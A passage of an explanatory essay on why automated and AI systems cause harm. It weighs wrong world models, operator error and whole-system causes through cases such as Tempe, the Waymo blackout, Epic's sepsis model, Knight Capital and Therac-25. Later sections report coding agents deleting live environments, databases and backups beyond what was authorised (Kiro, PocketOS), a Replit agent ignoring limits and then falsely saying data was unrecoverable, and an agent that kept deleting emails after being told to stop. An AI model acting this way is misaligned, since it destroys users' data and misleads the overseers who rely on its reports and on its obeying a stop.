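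A simple case comes close to the limit. A machine earns 1 per step while it runs, and at each step it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking for good. With a discount factor of 0.99, a model that leaves out this chance predicts a value of 100, when the true value is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.999), or about 91. Someone who checked the model's predictions one step at a time would find them right 999 times in 1,000.

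The lemma gives an upper bound, and many errors do far less damage, especially when the system can observe the result of each step and adjust. The bound doubles when the system uses the model to choose its plan. The model's estimate may be 9.9 too high for the chosen plan and 9.9 too low for the best one, for a possible loss of 19.8.

A planner that picks the action with the highest estimated value is likely to overestimate that action's value. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect "the optimizer's curse" in 2006. Imagine 100 actions, each truly worth 10, and a model whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest estimate will be about 15 on average, because it belongs to the action with the largest positive error. This does no harm when all the actions are equally good, but it can when they differ. Suppose the planner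 must choose between one familiar action, correctly valued at 10, and 100 untried actions that are each worth 5, with errors that have a standard deviation of 5. The highest estimate among the untried actions will be about 17.5 on average, so the planner will almost certainly choose an action worth half as much as the familiar one. The expected overestimate grows as the planner considers more untried actions.

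Systems that keep correcting their model as they work can still fail. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes one such failure, which engineers called "bursting". In the 1970s and 1980s, they found that adaptive controllers could run smoothly for a long time, suddenly break into oscillation and then settle down again.

For example, a controller might keep a tank at a set level by turning a valve. Each turn moves the level by 1 cm, but the controller has to estimate this from its own data. While the level is steady, the valve hardly moves, so the data fit almost any estimate, and noise can make the estimate drift. If it drifts to 0.4 cm per turn, then the next time the level is 1 cm too high, the controller makes 2.5 turns and leaves it 1.5 cm too low. The next correction leaves it 2.25 cm too high, and the one after that about 3.4 cm too low. These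 swings give the controller enough data to correct its estimate to 1 cm, and the level stays steady until the estimate drifts again. Because the steady period caused the failure, a long record without trouble is weak evidence that such a controller has the right model.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when its sensors first detected Herzberg.

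| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
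| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; too late to steer around it, and software holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; car sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | – | Safety driver takes the wheel at 39 mph |

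The sensors tracked Herzberg throughout, but the software failed to predict her path. Every time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it had no record of her moving across the road. It then based its prediction on how objects in the new class usually move. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along the lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. The software had a category for pedestrians but never put Herzberg in it, and its design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

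The lost time mattered because a correct prediction 3.9 seconds before impact would have left ample room to stop. The car was still about 74 metres away. At that speed it needed roughly 42 metres to stop, even though the software capped braking at 7 m/s² and limited how quickly it could increase.

Other design choices made the error deadly. Uber delayed emergency braking by one second because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a crash, the software did not brake hard to reduce the impact. These were decisions about how to act on an uncertain model of the world, so Tempe is not purely a case of a wrong model. But Uber needed them largely because it could not trust the model.

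Uber relied on the safety driver to step in. The driver was streaming a television show on a phone and had spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. The last long glance lasted from about 6 seconds to about 1 second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system, and that the contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers.

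A defender of the world-model view can accept that finding, because the driver's inattention explains only why nobody caught the error, which came from the software's false prediction. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's track when its classification changed. According to Fortune (2019), the company told investigators that its new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact. This is the company's own estimate for a crash it had already studied, but it suggests that a more accurate model of the world could have prevented the death without a new goal or a more attentive driver.

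### Hundreds of cars unsure at once

Waymo's robotaxis have no safety driver, but they can send questions to a remote assistant in uncertain situations. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but that a car may occasionally request a check to confirm its choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog, and some cars waited where they were.

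Waymo's data showed 1,593 stoppages among the just over 800 cars that entered the affected area, The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing in March 2026. Each stoppage lasted at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The county's transport agency, SFCTA, counted at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car by hand. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, and one delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

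Waymo had about 70 remote assistants. An example with invented figures shows how they could fall behind. If each of 800 cars needs a one-minute check once an hour, about 13 requests arrive each minute, and 70 people can handle them easily. If a blackout makes every car need a check after eight minutes of driving, the assistants can't keep up, and each car waits about two and a half minutes for every check. Cars can block a city if they are all uncertain for the same reason, even at a rate of uncertainty that would be harmless if spread out over time.

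This was not clearly a failure of the cars' world model. They recognised the dark signals and had a sensible rule for them, but they lacked the information that the power was out across the district. Part of Waymo's fix was to send them that information so that they could proceed more decisively. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, called the conditions unusual but foreseeable, and suggested that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could cause escalating delays.

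The facts are also disputed. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reported that the cars lost contact with their base when mobile service failed, but Waymo's executives told the hearing that a surge in requests had overwhelmed the assistants. More assistants would help with a surge but not with a lost connection. On Waymo's account, the case supports the world-model view less strongly than Tempe does, because the people who planned for outages were at least as wrong about the world as the cars' models were.

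### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

A decision-support model can predict its data accurately and still give dangerous advice. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example, a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network made the best predictions, but a simpler system trained on the same data learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

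The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. The model had therefore learned what happens to asthma patients who get intensive care, but the hospital needed to know what would happen to them at home.

Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care, 20% would die at home, and 11% of other patients die with ordinary care. The records contain only the 5% and 11% figures, so the model ranks asthma patients as the safer group and recommends sending them home. Following that advice would raise their death rate from 5% to 20%. The model correctly identifies the patients' present condition but mispredicts the effect of sending them home. More records of the same kind would make the 5% estimate more precise without correcting this error.

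The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients because, although they could see the asthma rule in the simpler system, they had no way to know what similar rules the network had learned. Caruana and colleagues later built a model that adds up separate, visible contributions from each factor and some pairs of factors. It was about as accurate as the best opaque methods. It learned the same false rule about asthma, but an expert could see the rule and remove it. That repair depends on someone recognising that a pattern makes no medical sense.

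### Bad data or a bad target?

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is easier to treat early. Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many US hospitals, built a model that warns staff when a patient is likely to develop sepsis. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. They measured its AUC, which is how often it gave a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but they found 0.63.

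At the alert threshold tested, the model missed 67% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. It raised alerts for 18% of all stays. Only 12% of those alerts were for patients with sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case.

Santoro blames the hospital's data, arguing that staff entered laboratory results and vital signs late or in fields the model could not read, and that a clinician working from the same records would have been just as poorly informed. Santoro therefore groups the case with Minab, as one caused by faulty information rather than a faulty system.

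Critics of the model instead blame the target it was trained to predict. Epic used billing codes as a stand-in for sepsis, and signs that clinicians had begun treatment as a stand-in for its onset. A model trained this way can score well by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis, which is of little use to the doctor. The problem would then be a misspecified goal, much like that of the care-management software that predicted cost.

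Later evidence favours the critics. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the model on more than 77,000 stays at the same hospital. The model's AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to about the level of chance when the researchers also excluded predictions made after clinicians had recognised the illness. Late data entry alone would not obviously produce that pattern, but a target tied to doctors' actions would. In Wong and colleagues' study, 60% of the patients whom the model missed still received antibiotics in good time, so the clinicians had information that the model did not use. Some of it may have come from the bedside, so this does not prove that the records were complete.

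Local conditions probably mattered as well. Lyons and colleagues (2023) found that the model's AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.73 across nine hospitals in one network. The news site STAT reported that when Epic overhauled the model in 2022, the company adopted a more standard definition of sepsis onset, made the model rely less on antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. The first two changes address the target, and the third addresses differences between hospitals. Santoro's explanation may account for some of the missed cases, but it leaves out the fault that best fits the evidence.

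Even a weak model can be useful. In a randomised trial in one emergency department, showing the model's warnings to doctors and pharmacists cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3 (Tarabichi and colleagues, 2022).

### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is for the system to detect unfamiliar inputs and then slow down, stop or ask for help. It can check whether its confidence is low, whether several separately trained models give different answers, or whether an input looks improbable given the training data. None of these tests is dependable. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) reports that models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assigned a higher probability to pictures of house numbers, which were not in their training data, than to the photographs of animals and vehicles.

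False alarms limit how sensitive a detector can be. If a car checks the scene ten times a second and wrongly flags one familiar scene in 1,000, it will raise a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. A less sensitive detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more unfamiliar scenes. This kind of detector would not have caught the pneumonia model's problem, because patients with asthma were a familiar part of its data.

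Another remedy is a **shield**, a separate component that checks each proposed action and blocks unsafe ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) describes a formal version. Designers state a safety rule and build a simplified model of the surroundings. They then calculate the set of situations in which the system can keep to the rule whatever happens next, and the shield blocks any action that would take the system outside that set.

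Suppose the reservoir holds 100 units and can gain at most 15 in an hour. A shield could let the controller hold back water for an hour when the level is 80, since it can't rise above 95, but forbid this at 90. This works even if the controller's storm forecast is useless. But if the gauge reads 80 when the true level is 90, the shield will approve an action that could flood the valley. Safety then depends on the shield's model instead of the controller's, though the shield's is usually simpler.

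It therefore helps if the shield senses the world independently of the system it checks. The car in Tempe had such a shield in Volvo's built-in emergency braking system. Uber disabled it during automated driving because Uber's radar and Volvo's used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the braking system's sensors worked perfectly. The system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the speed at impact to below 10 mph in the other three.

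In staged deployment, developers start with a few closely monitored uses and expand as results come in. This finds common errors but often misses rare ones. As a rule of thumb, if something has not happened in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n (with 95% confidence). Uber's cars had driven the Tempe test route about 50,000 times before the crash. Even if all those trips had used the same software, 50,000 trips without hitting a pedestrian would not have ruled out a rate of one collision in about 17,000 trips.

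Expansion can also create conditions that were absent in the early stages. Waymo introduced its confirmation checks as a precaution during early deployment. They worked in smaller outages but failed when a large blackout affected a large fleet.

### Will better models remove the problem?

One objection is that wrong world models are a temporary problem. Sensors and predictions keep improving, and engineers could fix the Tempe error. Waymo told the San Francisco hearing that its cars there had 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers. Shah and colleagues expect AI mistakes to cause severe harm much less often than misuse or misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, already works well against human mistakes. They therefore left mistakes out of their plan. But they also recommend keeping AI systems out of situations with extreme stakes, and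 operating a dam or a weapon may already be such a situation.

The objection is probably right about errors that recur often enough for engineers to study. Waymo's record with floods shows why rarer ones are harder. In April 2026, one of its cars detected a flooded stretch of road that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in May and updated the software, but another car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). The same article reports that in November, cars in San Francisco did roughly the opposite, stopping in intersections instead of driving through the water, and the company paused its service there.

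Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports that some cars also entered closed construction lanes because the software failed to recognise the conditions or gave priority to avoiding other hazards. As Waymo expanded to 15 US cities, its cars kept meeting situations they were not prepared for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). A better model does not guarantee fewer failures in total. If the failure rate per mile halves while the fleet drives four times as far, the number of failures doubles.

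Some errors would also remain even if the model were much better. Reasoning cannot recover a measurement that nobody took, although a good system might notice that it is missing. If hospitals never send asthma patients home, a model trained on hospital records cannot learn from those records alone what would happen to these patients there. It needs an experiment or outside medical knowledge. More capable systems may be better at finding such knowledge, so the strongest form of the objection is about systems that look for what they don't know. Until systems do this reliably, designers will keep handing unfamiliar cases to people, as Uber and Waymo did.

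## The view that the operator is the main problem

Those who see the operator as the main problem argue that machines with reasonable goals and adequate models of the world still cause disasters because people use them badly. They doubt designers' assumption that people will deal well with the unfamiliar cases handed to them. They add that operators can do harm long before an emergency, by installing a system wrongly or giving it careless instructions.

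Improving the machine may not prevent operator errors. A company can sell one well-tested product to a thousand hospitals, and the staff at each could still set it up wrongly, misread it or switch it off. A more powerful machine can also do more harm when it is given a bad instruction.

### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

In *Human Error* (1990), the psychologist James Reason classified unsafe acts into four types by what the person was trying to do. The table applies these types to the reservoir.

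| Type | What goes wrong | Example at the dam | What tends to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | The plan is right, but the person does something else | An engineer means to enter a storm probability of 0.05 and types 0.005 | A screen that queries unusual values |
| Lapse | The person forgets a step | An engineer tests the flood alarm and forgets to switch it back on | A checklist |
| Mistake | The person does what they planned, but the plan is wrong | An engineer rejects advice to release water, wrongly believing the lake has room for the storm | Training and better information |
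| Violation | The person knowingly breaks a rule | An engineer skips a compulsory second check to finish on time | Supervision, and rules that fit the time available |

Training can prevent mistakes but does little to prevent slips, which skilled people make because they do familiar tasks without much thought. People often commit violations because following the rule would make the job take too long, and they rarely want to cause harm.

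Automation also creates **mode confusion**, in which the operator has a wrong model of the machine, thinking it is in one mode when it is in another, so a familiar action has an unexpected effect. In January 1992, an Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. One explanation investigators considered likely is that the crew meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees while the dial was in the mode for rate of descent, where "33" meant 3,300 feet a minute, roughly four times as fast.

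In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley describe three problems with how people use automation. Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is ignoring or switching off automation that would help. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a task without considering how this will affect the people who have to work with it. These categories can overlap. Ignoring sepsis alerts because seven in eight are false is disuse, and a nurse who does this may miss a real case, but the hospital that installed the alerts may also have committed abuse.

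### One server out of eight

Knight Capital, a large US share-trading firm, had software that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The software was not AI, but it acted on its own and very fast. In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the firm's eight servers but missed the last one. That server still held a function Knight had stopped using years before, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched that function on. The function was supposed to stop sending small orders once it had filled the customer's order, but it no longer could because Knight had moved the part of the program that counted the shares.

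On 1 August, the software sent four million unintended orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, according to City AM's *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013). The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Knight traded more than 397 million shares and lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Missing the server was probably a slip or a lapse. Knight's staff then made a mistake in Reason's sense. They thought the new code was at fault and removed it from the seven servers where it worked, which allowed the old function to run on those servers too.

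Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that identified an error, but nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts.

The software's goal of filling customers' orders was sound, and nobody had to make a hard judgement about the world. The case therefore supports the operator view well, but it gives little reason to blame the technician. The SEC charged the firm. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* lists among the firm's failures a lack of controls to ensure that staff installed new code properly and to keep old code from running. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* notes that Knight had not connected its risk-monitoring tool to its order system, so trading did not stop automatically when the firm passed its own limits.

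If a technician who copies code by hand misses one server in 1,000, about one in every 125 updates to eight servers will be incomplete. A second person who catches nine in ten of these misses would reduce that to one in 1,250. A firm that relies on one careful technician accepts the higher rate, even if it never calculates it.

### Was the Kiro outage a user error?

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, had an outage in December 2025 that involved Kiro, its AI coding agent. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the outage lasted 13 hours and that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening. One of the newspaper's anonymous sources said Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to TechTarget.

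Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person working by hand. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. Amazon said no customers had contacted it about the interruption.

In the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Employees said that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineer did not need a second person's approval, which was normally required.

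Amazon is right that the outage could not have happened without a misconfigured role. But the permissions explain only why Kiro could delete the environment, not why it chose to. Huang (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that users authorise tasks while agents choose the individual operations. Amazon's engineers had asked for help with code, and nobody had authorised Kiro to decide that deleting a live environment was the right repair.

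Amazon could answer that access controls exist because engineers and their tools sometimes choose badly. These controls let a company decide which bad choices take effect, even though it can't prevent them all. Amazon's response fits this argument, because the company made peer review compulsory for access to live systems.

Amazon's further claim that AI was involved only by "coincidence", which The Decoder quotes, needs more support. The company said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Testing this would require comparing how often people and agents with the same permissions make destructive changes, and Amazon's statement includes no such figures.

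### One wrong instruction, 18,000 emails

Operators can also make mistakes when they instruct a system. At a large US retailer, an employee who was using AI to automate customer emails made a mistake in the instructions, and the system sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 people in under six hours. Thousands of them contacted the company. At a consumer electronics company, a mistaken prompt caused a flagship device to be listed at an 85% discount for three hours, and more than 700 customers ordered it.

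Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* attributes both stories to Leeron Walter, a vice president at Teramind, who told them to Bloomberg. Teramind sells software for monitoring employees, so it benefits when companies worry about this kind of error. Walter's account names neither company. It also omits the wording of both prompts, so an outsider can't tell whether the AI carried out a wrong instruction or misread a vague one.

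The retailer's case does show how automation multiplies an ordinary error. A clerk who misunderstood the same instruction and spent two minutes on each email would have sent about 180 in six hours, and the software sent 100 times as many. The clerk might also have wondered why so many customers were getting refunds, or a customer might have complained in time to stop most of the emails.

These systems, like the agent told to reduce customer cancellations, got their objective from an operator, so the cases fit either view, but the two views suggest different remedies. Someone who blames the objective would want an agent that checks what the user means before contacting thousands of people, while someone who blames the operator would want the employee to test the prompt on a few orders first.

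### The Tesla verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot helps with steering and speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. McGee dropped a phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

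In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, so most of the $243 million total did not depend directly on the 33% finding.

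Tesla had argued that the driver, McGee, was entirely at fault, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025). The *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote with other business groups, makes the fullest case for this position. According to the brief, McGee overrode the car's driver-assistance features by pressing the accelerator and steering with one hand. It also argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that drivers don't need a warning that distraction is dangerous.

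The victims' side said that the car should have had three more safeguards: a system to stop drivers from using Autopilot on roads like this one, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The Chamber replies that these were not standard in 2019 and that the extra braking could have caused new crashes, because a car that brakes for a false alarm may be hit from behind. The risk of new crashes is a fair objection to the braking system but a weaker one to the camera, which need not brake the car.

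*Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that the victims' side also argues that Tesla misled McGee about how safe Autopilot was. McGee testified to trusting the technology too much and expecting the car to brake for an obstacle. How far this supports their case depends on what McGee would have done in an ordinary car. If McGee looked away because the car seemed able to cope, Tesla's design and marketing helped cause the error, but if McGee would have reached for the phone anyway, the cause was ordinary distraction and Autopilot made little difference. McGee's testimony favours the first explanation, but a driver in that position has an obvious reason to give it.

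Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeal court to throw out the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). In November, Tesla was still pursuing its appeal and blaming the crash on McGee's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

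Even if the verdict stands, the jury's percentages divide legal responsibility and don't measure how much of the harm each party caused. If the crash required both a distracted driver and a car without a suitable safeguard, correcting either one would have prevented all of the harm.

### How design makes errors likely

The main reply to the operator view is that designers often give people jobs that people do badly. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms and flight decks. Designers who consider operators unreliable try to replace them, but they automate only the tasks they know how to automate. The operator has to do the rest, watch the machine, and take over when it fails.

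Bainbridge explained why both of these remaining jobs are hard. Research on attention had found that even motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Operators also cannot check each decision as it happens if the machine decides faster or uses more information than a person can. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and operators have to use them when something unusual has gone wrong, so they need more skill than they did before automation.

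Improving a machine can make its operator less reliable. Suppose a car needs its driver to step in 20 times every million miles, and the driver fails to do so 5% of the time. That makes one crash per million miles. Engineers then improve the car so that it needs help only twice per million miles. At 12,000 miles a year, the driver now has to step in about once every 40 years and gets no practice. If the driver's failure rate rises to 40%, there will be 0.8 crashes per million miles. The car needs help a tenth as often, but the crash rate falls by only 20%, and an investigator would find an inattentive driver behind every crash.

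Operators can also learn bad habits from using a machine, as they did with the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine controlled by ordinary software. It gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and at least three of them died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

The machine often stopped with messages such as "Malfunction 54", which the operating manual did not explain. One therapist reported that on some days there were about 40 dose-rate faults. After many of these faults, the operator could continue by pressing a single key, P for "proceed". Patients were usually unharmed, so operators learned to press it.

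In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, mistakenly typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons, then corrected it within seconds. The software couldn't handle such a quick correction and left the machine with a dangerous combination of settings. The machine fired, then stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54" and showed that the patient had received far less than the full dose. The operator pressed P, and the machine fired again. The patient, who should have received 180 rads, received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 and died five months later.

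An investigator could call pressing P an operator error, since it meant ignoring a warning. But the machine had given the same kind of warning many times when nothing was wrong, and this time its display showed an underdose. The fault appeared only when an operator typed quickly, so experienced operators were more likely to trigger it. Earlier versions of the machine had hardware that blocked such overdoses, but the manufacturer left it out of the Therac-25 and relied on software.

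Medical-device standards now use the term "use error" instead of "user error". Under the international standard IEC 62366, a use error is an act or omission by the user that leads to a result different from what the manufacturer intended or the user expected. It may come from a poor match between the user, the controls, the task and the surroundings. The standard treats deliberate abnormal use separately. In practice, the new term makes manufacturers look for likely errors and test their designs with users, instead of adding a warning to the manual.

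### Who takes the blame

Blaming operators can also protect the technology and the company behind it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term **moral crumple zone** for cases in which people blame the nearest human for the failure of a system that person barely controlled. The human absorbs the blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447. Many people see the same pattern in Tempe, where prosecutors charged the safety driver and not Uber.

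Experiments provide some support for the idea. Accounting Today's *Who is ultimately responsible for an organization's AI* describes research in which people judging mistakes with moral consequences assigned more responsibility to a human working with an AI than to one working with another human, even when they were judging themselves. The researchers suggest that people see an AI as having less freedom to choose. Another study found that people blamed the human more for an AI's mistakes if the system merely had a manual mode. These results show a bias in how people assign blame, but not that the blame is undeserved in a particular case. The Tesla jury assigned a third of the blame to the manufacturer.

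Contracts can assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that a major AI provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Two US senators have proposed a law that could make both the builders of AI agents and the businesses that run them liable if the agents hack something.

Managers disagree about who should be held responsible when an AI agent makes a consequential mistake. Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026) draws on a survey of 1,416 leaders and employees at US companies. About a quarter of managers chose the employee using the agent, another quarter chose that employee's manager, and a similar share chose the company's risk team. About 10% chose the vendor, and about 10% were unsure, according to Entrepreneur.

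About three-quarters therefore chose someone on the operating side, but disagreed about who. This could be dangerous if each of the three assumes another is checking the agent. Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?* reports that Jeremy Korst, who helped lead the study, told Bloomberg that senior executives most often said they had never thought about the question. In the same survey, 17% of managers let AI act on its own with monitoring or spot checks, while 48% required a person's approval before it acted. The rest used AI only for suggestions or drafts.

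### What remains of the operator view

The reply is most convincing for errors of supervision, when people have little time and the machine leaves them little to do. It is less convincing for set-up and instruction, when people usually have time to check their work. With the machines they had, Knight could have compared its eight servers before the market opened, and Amazon could have enforced a second approval before the outage. An employee at the retailer could have held back the first minute's output, about 50 emails, and would probably have found the mistake by comparing them with customers' orders.

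They did require someone with the authority to insist on them, often a manager. The operator view is therefore more persuasive when "operator" includes the organisation that runs the system. In 1995 the aviation specialist Neil Johnston suggested that it helps to separate individual from organisational errors by considering whether another person with the same training would probably have done the same thing in the same situation. Operators at several hospitals learned to carry on despite the Therac-25's alarms, so replacing one of them would have changed little. At Knight, another technician might have remembered the eighth server that day, but some technician would have missed one eventually.

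The test's result is less clear for McGee. Many drivers look at their phones, but few do so while accelerating towards a stop sign. When someone knowingly breaks a rule they could easily have followed, the error is still their own, even if a camera could have caught it. Designers can make such violations rarer, but they can't remove the operator's part in them without taking away the operator's control.

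But systems sometimes do harm even when operators do what the task requires. Huang describes an investor who used a coding agent from Replit and wrote key limits in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the records of 1,206 executives and then wrongly told the investor that the records were unrecoverable. A researcher at Meta told an agent to stop deleting emails, and it continued until she ended the process by hand. These operators gave clear instructions and were watching the results, so operator error explains little of what happened.

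In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, with a single call to the company's cloud provider, Railway. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Nobody supervising the agent could realistically have stopped it in that time. The loss could only have been prevented earlier, when people at several companies decided what the agent could reach and what a single call could delete.

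## The view that accidents come from the whole system

At PocketOS, a different choice by the agent, tighter limits on its access or separate backups would each have prevented the loss. People who hold the fourth view think most serious accidents are like this. They argue that harm comes from how parts interact, sometimes when every part works as specified, so investigators who look for a single cause fix too little.

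### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed this view after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984). According to *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011), Perrow thought two properties together make a system prone to accidents. The first is **interactive complexity**, which means that parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't see or quickly understand. The second is **tight coupling**, which means that a change in one part spreads to others before anyone can step in. Perrow argued that unforeseeable accidents are inevitable in systems with both properties, which is why he called such accidents "normal".

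Perrow classed dams as tightly coupled but simple. A dam becomes more complex when it runs on software, takes forecasts from an outside company and needs an engineer's approval by phone.

Perrow also doubted that safety devices would solve the problem, because each one adds parts that can interact with the rest. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as a safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that people should not build systems of this kind if their accidents would be catastrophic.

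Dulac and colleagues consider this too pessimistic. They accept that backups add complexity, but point out that designers can also remove a hazard, simplify the system or loosen its coupling. Air traffic control, for example, divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. Some protections, such as lifeboats, also work without anyone having to predict what will cause the accident.

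Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, extends the argument to accidents in which no part fails. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The lander's software had to shut down the engines when sensors in the legs detected touchdown. The sensors gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded in the air. Engineers expected this, but nobody put it in the software's requirements. The software probably treated the signal as a landing and shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface.

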